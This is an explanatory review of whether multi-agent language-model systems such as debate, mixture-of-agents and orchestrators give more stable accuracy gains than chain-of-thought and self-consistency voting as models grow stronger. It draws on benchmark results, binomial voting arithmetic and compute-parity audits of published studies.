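# Do multi-agent systems of language models give more stable gains than single-agent prompting as models grow stronger?

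## What is being compared, and what would make a gain stable?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation, one word fragment (a token) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A call is one request to the model together with its reply, and the context is the text the model can read during that call. Since 2022 researchers have raised the accuracy of models on reasoning questions without retraining them, by changing what goes into the calls and how many calls they make. Some methods use a single model, while others run several copies of a model, or several different models, that read one another's answers.

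Researchers usually call each of these copies an agent. Motger (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, gives the common definition of an agent as a system that uses a language model to reason, plan, remember and use tools in pursuit of a goal. In much of the work on reasoning, though, an agent is just a model with its own instructions. A single-agent system is one model working in one continuous context, with or without tools. A multi-agent system has two or more model instances, and at least one reads what another has written. A method's gain is its accuracy minus that of a named baseline on the same tasks, in percentage points.

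### One question through six methods

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a school arithmetic problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems, which is 595.

In direct answering, the model reads the question and writes only a number, all in one call. Chain-of-thought also takes one call, but the model writes its intermediate steps first: 175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got models to do this by placing a few worked solutions before the question. In one of the paper's examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The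 model wrongly answers 27 when the solutions placed before the question contain only final answers, and correctly answers 9 when they include the steps.

Next, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used the randomness in a model's choice of words to produce several answers and vote on them. Self-consistency sends the same question m times, takes the final answer aᵢ from each chain of thought, and returns the answer a with the highest count Σ 1(aᵢ = a). Five samples on the gem question might give 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595, and the vote returns 595. This takes five model calls, none of which reads another's output, and an ordinary program counts the votes. The original experiments used 40 samples per question.

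In debate, the agents do read each other's answers. Du and colleagues print a transcript in which two agents tackle the gem question. One solves it at once, while the other makes a mistake in its algebra and answers 225. Each then receives the other's full solution and is asked to update its answer. The mistaken agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but subtracts 35 a second time when it counts the emeralds, and arrives at 560. After one more exchange, it reaches the correct answer, 595. Counting the independent answers as the first round, this debate takes six calls, with two agents over three rounds. The paper's usual setting of three agents and two rounds also takes six.

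Mixture-of-agents replaces the discussion with a model that reads all the answers and writes a new one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), several "proposers" answer in parallel, and an "aggregator" receives their answers with a warning that some may be wrong. Because it writes its own solution, the aggregator can correct an error that every proposer made, but it can also get the answer wrong when most proposers were right. With three proposers, the gem question takes four calls. In the full, layered version, six models answer, six read those answers and answer again, and one writes the final text, for 13 calls.

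An orchestrator divides the task instead of repeating it. For the gem question, it would use one call to split up the work, give the rubies to one worker and the emeralds to another, and add up the results in a fourth call. But the emerald worker needs the ruby count, so it has to wait for the ruby worker or work out that count itself. The design fits tasks whose parts are independent. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent plans a search and launches several subagents that look for information in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Searching is an agentic task, one that takes many steps of acting on an environment and responding to the results, and each step adds calls. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of calls on the order of k for a single agent taking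 k steps. For an orchestrator running n workers over r rounds, it is on the order of r × n × k, plus the orchestrator's own r calls.

| Method | What the model instances read | Calls on the gem question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | The question, often with worked examples | 1, with a longer reply |
| Self-consistency | The question only | 5 (five samples) |
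| Debate | The question, then the other agents' solutions | 6 (three agents, two rounds) |
| Mixture-of-agents | Proposers: the question; aggregator: all proposals | 4 (three proposers, one aggregator) |
| Orchestrator with workers | Workers: their own part; orchestrator: the question and all results | 4 (two workers) |

Papers differ on where single-agent methods end and multi-agent methods begin. Du and colleagues label majority voting "multi-agent", although the model generates each sample without access to the others. Kim and colleagues' multi-agent systems include an "independent" design in which agents work in isolation and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. A published "multi-agent gain" may therefore involve little or no communication between agents.

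### Why communication looked promising

Voting discards a correct answer that is in the minority. In *Exchange-of-Thought*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that for most of the questions voting got wrong on three reasoning datasets, at least one sample contained the right answer. A reader able to follow the arguments might have recognised it.

Liang and colleagues argued that a single agent checking its own work stops producing new ideas once it has become confident in a solution. They called this "Degeneration-of-Thought", and *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) summarises their argument. An opponent with another solution might lead the agent to reconsider. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that chain-of-thought gets worse as problems become more complex and contexts longer,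 so splitting a long task among agents with short contexts could also help.

However, the single agent also keeps improving. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had long seen little reason to run many prompts when one careful prompt to a leading model was usually enough, but that Anthropic's account of its Research system changed his mind. Academic opinion has also moved in the opposite direction. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) cites analyses in which teams improved only modestly on strong single agents. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) still leave open whether a team adds anything to a good model with chain-of-thought, or only adds instability.

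### The first results

Du and colleagues ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model, with 100 questions in each of the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the scores were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate's gain on GSM8K was therefore 8 points over a single agent but 4 points, or four questions, over voting. The paper gives the voting score a margin of ±3.9 points, which is the variation expected from the choice of 100 questions alone, √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100). The arithmetic gain is much less likely to be due to chance. Debate also used twice as many calls as a vote among three agents, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better on questions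 that require combining several facts when both sides have equal thinking tokens.

Du and colleagues also reported that in some transcripts every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which voting on the initial answers could not have done. They acknowledged that in other cases agents converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

Exchange-of-Thought, published in December 2023, asked who should read whom. Yin and colleagues compared four patterns, each with three models:

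- In Memory, every model writes its reasoning to a shared log and reads the whole log.
- In Report, one central model reads the other two, and they read only the central one.
- In Relay, the models form a ring and each reads its predecessor.
- In Debate, two models read each other while a third reads both and sends nothing back.

If a model rereading its own last answer counts as a message, a round takes 9 messages in Memory, 7 in Report, 6 in Relay and 7 in Debate. The names can mislead, because the procedure of Du and colleagues, in which every agent reads the others' answers, resembles Memory more than Debate.

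Yin and colleagues added a confidence check to stop bad reasoning from spreading. A model's confidence is the share of rounds in which it gave its own most frequent answer, and they tell the models in the prompt that a value below 0.5 suggests a mistake. On GSM8K, the check raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average. But the signal is crude, since the agent that went from 225 to 560 to 595 on the gem question would have a confidence of one third when it reached the right answer. The exchange stops when all three models agree, or after five rounds with a majority vote, so a question takes between 3 and 15 calls.

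The main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 (again the 0301 version) on ten datasets, with five runs each. The baselines were ordinary chain-of-thought, a variant with longer worked examples, self-consistency (voting over 3, 5 or 10 samples), and progressive-hint prompting, which feeds a model its earlier answers as hints. Over the six mathematics datasets, the four patterns averaged between 87.2% and 87.5%, against 81.7% for chain-of-thought. Yin and colleagues single out progressive-hint prompting as the strongest existing method and report leads of 3.0 to 3.3 points over it. But ten-sample voting scored 86.6% in the same comparison, against 84.2% for progressive-hint prompting, and the patterns led it by only 0.6 to 0.9 points. On GSM8K, ten-sample voting with the longer examples reached 89.2% and beat all four patterns. Communication clearly improved on a single chain of thought,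 but its difference from ten-sample voting was small and could be positive or negative depending on the dataset and the prompt.

### Three things "stable" can mean

Yin and colleagues also tested their method on stronger models. On GSM8K, it beat five-sample voting by 3.2 points with GPT-3.5, 1.0 with GPT-4 and 1.4 with Claude-2. They concluded that the method adapts to various models, which is fair because all three gains are positive. The drop from 3.2 to 1.0 might matter more to someone deciding whether to build such a system for next year's model. Variation between runs also matters to anyone who can run the system only once. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the standard deviation between runs was 2.8 points for the Memory pattern and 1.0 for plain chain-of-thought.

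These readers want different kinds of stability. A gain has a consistent sign if it stays positive across tasks and models. It has a lasting size if it does not shrink as models improve. It is repeatable if a second run of the same method, on the same model and questions, gives about the same figure. The literature often does not distinguish between these meanings. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* describes gains as consistent because they appear in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which refers to their sign. Li and colleagues focus on the variance of outputs. They evaluate the team designs on one 7-billion-parameter model, so their results cannot show whether a gain lasts as models improve.

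The three properties can come apart completely. The methods and figures in this table are invented:

| Method | Arithmetic, weaker model | Arithmetic, stronger model | Planning, weaker model | Planning, stronger model | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +8 | +2 | +6 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Q | +5 | +5 | +4 | +4 | 6 |
| R | +6 | +6 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 |

Method P always helps, and its gain varies little between runs, but most of that gain disappears with the stronger model. Method Q's average gain stays the same with the stronger model, but if its runs follow a normal distribution, about one arithmetic run in five will show a loss. Method R gives the same result every time and holds up as the model improves, but it would be a mistake to use it for planning.

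Whether a gain keeps its size as models grow stronger also depends on how it is measured. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% removes a quarter of the errors, and so does raising it from 96% to 97%. The gain falls from 10 percentage points to 1, but the share of errors removed stays the same. When a model is already close to the top of a benchmark, a gain measured in points shrinks partly because the benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

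### What counts as a stronger model

Judging whether a gain lasts as models grow stronger requires a way to rank the models. The early papers used size. Wei and colleagues tested models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Size works well within one family, but developers do not always disclose it. Even in 2022, Wei and colleagues could only presume the sizes of the OpenAI models they named. Ranking by generation, as with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, avoids this problem but does not measure how much stronger one model is than another.

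Kim and colleagues used the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They estimated the value themselves for models the firm had not rated. The index is convenient for comparing models from different companies, provided everyone uses the same edition. GPT-5.2 has a value of 75 in Kim and colleagues' paper and 51 on version 4.0, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, because the newer edition replaced tests that top models had largely mastered with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) then gave agentic tasks more weight in version 4.1, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka sensibly keeps a separate card for each version of a model's score.

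The remaining option is the model's own single-agent score on the task at hand. It can disagree sharply with the index. Across Kim and colleagues' models, the correlation between the index and average single-agent performance on their six agentic benchmarks was only 0.45. They also tested three newer models, all with an index of 75, on a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent | Best multi-agent system | Gain in points |
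|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 14 |

Three models that are equally strong by the index gained very different amounts, and the one with the best single-agent score on the task gained least. This second result should be read with care as evidence that teams help weaker models more, because the gain is the team's score minus the single-agent score. An unlucky single-agent run will make a model look weak and its gain look large, even if the team performed no better than usual.

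## What happens to the gains from chain-of-thought and voting as models get stronger?

Chain-of-thought started out as a technique for large models. Wei and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with three sizes of PaLM, a Google model family from 2022. Adding reasoning steps to the solved examples in the prompt lowered accuracy from 4.9% to 4.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 9.6% to 29.9% for the 62-billion model and from 17.9% to 56.9% for the 540-billion model. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion model clearly benefited on this test. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest model converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

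The gain from chain-of-thought already depended on how much room a model had to improve. On word problems that need a single operation, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 90.9% without chain-of-thought and 88.8% with it.

Wei and colleagues also tested what produced the gain. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning, which gave it only the extra computation. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as the baseline, so the gain seems to come from the model building on steps it writes before it answers. A model that writes such steps unprompted should already have most of the gain.

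The type of task mattered as much as model size. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

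To find out why, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a plan, such as a short program, and then compared different ways of carrying it out. Models recovered most of the gain when they worked through the plan step by step, but little when they answered straight from it. Running the program with a tool usually did better still. Chain-of-thought therefore helps mainly with carrying out calculations, which a tool can do instead.

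### Models that reason without being asked

By 2025 the claim about model strength had reversed. Developers had begun to sell reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before replying. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each question 25 times. As Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, the instruction to think step by step helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and does almost nothing for reasoning models. They contrast this with the 2022 finding that large models gain most.

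*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, July 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. It tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, using the same questions and the same answer-reading program for each technique. On eight Llama, Mistral and Granite models, average accuracy was 48.27% with no reasoning requested and 52.68% with chain-of-thought. Four prompts that asked for reasoning in more elaborate ways scored within 0.8 points of one another and of plain chain-of-thought. On four open-weight reasoning models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, asking for reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 0.51 points, which is within the noise.

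But reasoning itself still produced a large gain in at least one strong 2026 model, even though prompting for it no longer helped models that already reasoned. When Preet and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning, GPT-5.4 gained 12.74 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10. Giving the models eight times the reasoning budget then added only 0.48 to 2.10 points. Each figure is based on one answer per question, and multiple-choice questions may understate how much reasoning helps in open-ended mathematics.

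The likely explanation is training. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers now train models on large numbers of step-by-step solutions, so the models produce such solutions unprompted. An instruction to reason step by step is then redundant, and it may steer the model away from an approach that works better. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gives a possible example. A list of strict rules, including a ban on common sense, raised GPT-4o from 93% with ordinary chain-of-thought to 97% on 100 GSM8K problems. The same rules lowered GPT-5 from 96.36% to 94.00% on nearly the full test. Khan ran each question only once, and the GPT-4o gain amounts to four problems, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

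As models get stronger, prompts that add information seem to keep more of their benefit than prompts that only ask for effort. In code generation, *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that chain-of-thought produced small gains or losses for GPT-4o, while examples of both good and bad reasoning still helped a little. Qwen2.5 continued to benefit substantially from explicit prompting, so the decline in prompting gains is uneven across model families.

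### The direct answer is no longer what it was

All these gains are differences from a baseline, and the baseline has changed. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) compared models from December 2023 and September 2024 on logic questions. The newer models beat GPT-4 significantly only when the prompt contained no examples and no request for reasoning. The long replies from GPT-4o and Claude Opus showed that they were reasoning without being asked. The paper attributes this to hidden prompts, but the training that *Soft Guidance* describes would have the same effect.

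Ariel and colleagues measured how much this distorts the gain from chain-of-thought by comparing chain-of-thought with two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, they asked the model to give only the final answer. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 tokens, too few for any working. Their main set was 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. When asked for only the answer, these models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and most of those longer replies contained reasoning.

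Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, did this even more often with its reasoning mode switched off:

| Benchmark | Share of requested answers that ran long | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |

A simple rule connects the last two columns. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then the gain over requested answers should equal the gain over forced answers times the share of requested answers that are short. For MATH-500 that gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. For GSM8K it gives 1.5 against a measured 1.4, and for BIG-Bench Hard 9.9 against 8.0. So most of the gain that seems to be missing on mathematics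 was already in the baseline, in the long requested answers.

The choice of baseline can even decide whether stronger models gain more or less. On GSM8K, across the panel, each extra point of requested accuracy went with 0.32 points less gain from chain-of-thought. When Ariel and colleagues used forced answers to measure both accuracy and gain, each extra point of accuracy went with 0.34 points more gain. They estimated accuracy and gain from different prompt templates, so a lucky baseline run could not create the relationship by itself. On this test, the chain-of-thought instruction therefore tends to add less for stronger models, although written reasoning itself tends to add more.

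Small changes in prompt wording also affect how often models write long replies. Almost every GSM8K reply in the panel was long when the prompt had no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it explicitly banned showing any. Five solved examples that gave only the answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. Wei and colleagues used examples of that kind for their baseline in 2022, so a faithful repeat of their experiment on a current model would suppress much of its spontaneous reasoning and probably show a large gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The gain would almost disappear if the baseline prompt simply asked the question.

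Forced answers also have a drawback, since some models respond oddly when someone else begins their reply. Still, *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar estimate with a different method. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, strict instructions to give only the answer were followed just about 40% of the time and lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points.

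Ariel and colleagues report that the current flagship models of three leading developers cannot be run with reasoning switched off. A researcher who compares a multi-agent team with a "plain" call to one of these models is therefore comparing it with chain-of-thought. This makes a 5-point lead over a plain call in 2026 harder to achieve than the same lead over a model that wrote only a number.

### When a vote helps

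Voting works differently, because it does not change how the model reasons. It only chooses among answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a question has two options, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five samples is right when at least three are, which has probability

Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed over j = 3, 4 and 5.

Here C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose which j samples are right. For p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, and the vote is right 68.3% of the time. For p = 0.4 it is right only 31.7% of the time. The same calculation for other values gives:

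| One sample is right | Majority of five is right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.3% | −13.7 |
| 40% | 31.7% | −8.3 |
| 60% | 68.3% | +8.3 |
| 80% | 94.2% | +14.2 |
| 90% | 99.1% | +9.1 |
| 98% | 99.99% | +2.0 |

The gain from voting is largest when a single sample is right about three times in four. It is larger for a model that is 80% accurate on a question than for one that is 60% or 98% accurate, so the gain can rise and then fall as models improve, even if the voting procedure stays the same.

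However, a benchmark average can hide questions on which voting hurts. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is 60%, which suggests that voting would help. But a majority vote over five samples scores 99.1% on the first half and 16.3% on the second, or 57.7% overall. With many more samples, the score would approach 50%, because the vote would get nearly every question right in the first half and wrong in the second.

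When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over seven values at 10% each, a large enough vote still picks the right answer. If a single wrong answer takes 50%, the vote settles on that instead. A large vote picks the right answer only when it is the model's most common answer to that question. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is true only for questions that meet this condition.

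### Voting on recent models

In early results, larger models gained more from voting, which matches the rising part of the curve. According to Ariel and colleagues' survey of published claims, voting in the original self-consistency experiments added 3 to 6 points on arithmetic for a model with 20 billion parameters, and 9 to 23 points for models with 137 and 175 billion. With PaLM 540B, voting over forty samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

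Newer models score much closer to the maximum. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples. The smaller one, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose up to about ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. The larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used roughly 15 times as many tokens as one sample.

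The larger model's curve was also steadier. Loo takes this as a sign that the model's answers already agreed, so voting changed little. A simpler reason to expect a steadier curve is that sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%. For the same number of questions, it is three times as large at 90% as at 99%. Almost any method would produce a smooth curve near 100%, so the smoothness is weak evidence about whether the gain would reappear on harder questions.

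In Loo's procedure, a second model read all the samples and picked the most consistent answer, which makes it closer to mixture-of-agents than to self-consistency voting. The decline beyond 15 samples could come from the second model. The 1.6-point gain equals four fifths of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had left. Whether that justifies fifteen times the cost depends on how serious an error would be.

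Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight samples per question from open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models were already at about 95%, and voting removed nearly the same share of errors in both groups (25.0% and 24.9%). On the four other benchmarks, which left more room for improvement, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the other models', and the reasoning models also gained more points. These results suggest that voting adds few points for strong models on MATH-500 more because they have few errors left there than because voting works less well on strong models.

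The shares are equal even though reasoning has two opposite effects on voting. Althoubi could separate them because Qwen3 runs with reasoning on or off using the same parameters. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.297 to 0.487. Matching errors are harder to outvote than scattered ones like those in the seven-way example above, where the probability is about 0.14. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Althoubi tried to get the remaining questions right by giving more weight to confident answers, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain count.

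Althoubi's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared 64 votes with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, graduate-level science questions, and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. The overall score did not necessarily fall by a similar amount, because large gains on a minority of problems can outweigh small losses on the rest. Althoubi also looked for a low-compute way to predict which problems voting would hurt, but neither agreement among the first few samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty worked.

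Results for commercial models from late 2025 are mixed. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini gained from voting, mostly within the first five samples, while DeepSeek-v3.2 had almost nothing to gain because its accuracy was already 98%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy, which the paper attributes to voting getting 23% of easy problems wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the binomial formula, under which voting almost never fails on a question that the model usually gets right. A replication is needed to show whether the loss comes from the model or from how the experiment sorted problems and read answers.

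Voting helps less on agentic tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) took the majority answer of three complete runs and gained 0 to 2 points. Three votes would add only 4.8 points even in the ideal case with p = 0.6, but the paper also found that an early wrong action tends to commit the agent to a wrong path, so different runs fail in the same way. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer. When the system answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but 38 to 46% of the questions went unanswered.

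## How much of a multi-agent gain is only extra computation?

A team can beat a single call even if its members learn nothing from one another, because voting raises accuracy without any communication. In the binomial example above, a vote of five samples that are each right 80% of the time added 14.2 points. Five debaters who never changed their answers would show the same gain. Comparing a team with a single call therefore mixes the effect of communication with the effect of drawing more answers.

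In an early test from 2024, Huang and colleagues gave debate and self-consistency the same number of replies on GSM8K, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). Debate did not beat self-consistency with three agents and two rounds, the setting Du and colleagues had used. In the same year, Qineng Wang and colleagues reported that a single agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method, according to the survey of earlier work in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026).

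### How many samples a debate costs

Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE) is a set of rules for comparing multi-agent teams to single agents. Counting only calls would make the comparison unfair, because debating agents also use tokens to read each other's replies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore calculates how many independent samples one debate's tokens could produce.

Let one sample cost c + ℓ tokens, with c for the prompt and ℓ for the reply. A debate with K agents and T rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round, makes KT calls at that basic cost. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest replies of the K − 1 others, which adds (K − 1)ℓ tokens to each of K(T − 1) calls. The total is

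KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ.

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, with r = ℓ / (c + ℓ).

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that is output. Five agents over three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples, or 23 samples if a fifth of the tokens are output. If the agents reread all messages from earlier rounds, the total rises to 15 + 75r, or 30 samples. Counted the same way, the debate of Du and colleagues used as many tokens as 6 to 12 samples, while the vote used three samples.

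In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate with five agents and three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 single samples of 874 tokens each. This is close to the formula's estimate of 23, but it does not confirm the formula, because the share of output tokens doesn't match. Output would be 13% of the debate's tokens with r = 0.2, but it is 32% in the logs. No value of r fits, since even r = 1 gives only 15/55, or 27%. One possible reason is that token counts can omit prompt text stored from an earlier call, as the paper warns. The formula is useful for planning an experiment, but the final comparison needs measured tokens.

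Comparing a multi-agent team with a baseline does not always require giving them equal computation. If the baseline uses no more computation than the team and scores at least as well, any extra computation the team used did not improve its score. To show that communication helps, the team has to beat a baseline that used at least as much computation. If the baseline used less, the team may have won because of communication or because of the extra computation, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

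### One gain, split into its parts

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses the first step of the debate as its baseline, so the baseline always takes less computation than the full debate. Five agents answer independently, and a vote on those answers gives the baseline score. The same agents then revise their answers twice in debate and vote again. The baseline takes five model calls, compared with 15 for the whole debate.

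They ran this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with seven benchmarks: arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects, two tests of common sense and one of agreement with human preferences. The averages over the 14 combinations were:

| Stage | Average accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one agent | 67.0% | |
| Vote on five first answers | 74.7% | +7.6 |
| Vote after two revisions | 71.5% | −3.1 |

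The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single run. Sampling added 7.6 points, and the discussion then lowered the score by 3.1. Further discussion did not recover the loss, and average accuracy was 69.5% after three revisions and 69.1% after five.

The loss came almost entirely from mathematics. Averaged over the two models, debate scored 15.0 points lower than a vote on the agents' first answers on arithmetic, and 6.7 points lower on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the average difference was less than 0.1 points. The worst case was Qwen on arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% for the first vote to 76% after two revisions. With GPT-3.5, however, Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting on arithmetic by almost 13 points. Debate can therefore strongly help or strongly hurt on the same kind of task, and an average over seven benchmarks is a poor way to predict which will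 happen with a new model.

When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, the vote scored 93.7% and debate at most 89.0%. They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two benchmarks. On GSM8K, it scored 75.7% in a single run, 94.3% with a vote and at most 94.0% with debate. The single-run score is suspicious, because the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 87.1%. Perhaps the scoring program could not read many of the larger model's answers. If so, voting and debate mostly recovered answers the model already had, and the 19-point gain does not reflect better reasoning.

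### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same accounting to nine published studies with 516 combinations of team, model and benchmark, and sorted the single-agent baselines into four categories. In the table, a greedy pass is a single call in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and a negative difference means the team scored lower.

| Category | Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Mean difference in points |
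|---|---|---|---|
| A | One greedy pass | 358 | −3.2 |
| B | Several samples, combined without communication | 360 | −5.1 |
| C | One agent under the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens or steps | 114 | −1.2 |
| D | The best scores at similar cost, read from a sweep over many budgets | 2 | +2.0 |

Across categories B and C, the mean difference is −4.2 points, and the team failed to beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons. The category averages come from different studies, so the change from −5.1 to −1.2 is not evidence that teams do better when budgets match. Category C contains only two studies: the experiment with equal thinking tokens and part of the work by Kim and colleagues.

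Comparing the same team against different baselines is more informative. Five of the studies report both a single greedy pass and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 its lead disappeared against the sampled baseline. We can't conclude that sampling explains all 53 cases, because only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy pass were clearly larger than the noise. Many of the others may have been luck.

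In 356 of the 516 combinations, at least one baseline matched or beat the team while using no more of a known resource. In 51, the team beat a baseline that had the same resource limit or used more resources. The remaining 109 are undecided, because the team beat only baselines that used fewer resources or the study did not report enough about resource use.

Unequal tools can distort a comparison as badly as unequal sampling. One multi-agent team designed by human experts scored 96.5% on a benchmark where a vote over five samples from a single agent scored 57.0%. This 39.5-point lead is by far the largest in the audit, but the team had specialised tools and checks that the single agent lacked. Giving both sides the same tools would show how much of the lead came from teamwork.

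Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges, so the average of −4.2 describes this collection rather than the whole literature. The average also depends heavily on a study by Zhang and colleagues, without which it is −2.9. In that study, a framework called AgentVerse scored between 5% and 25% with Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks where the same model scored between 40% and 86% with chain-of-thought. A drop that large looks more like a software fault than poor collaboration between agents. Leaving out this one pairing of framework and model changes the average to −3.6.

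Like the sceptical studies, studies by a system's inventors may be biased. Ke and colleagues, who introduced MAS-Orchestra, reported that it scored 8.9 points above sampled baselines. A later study with some of the same authors put it 2.4 points behind. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the change can't be attributed to the inventors' enthusiasm alone, but inventors also usually have the most practice in making their own system work.

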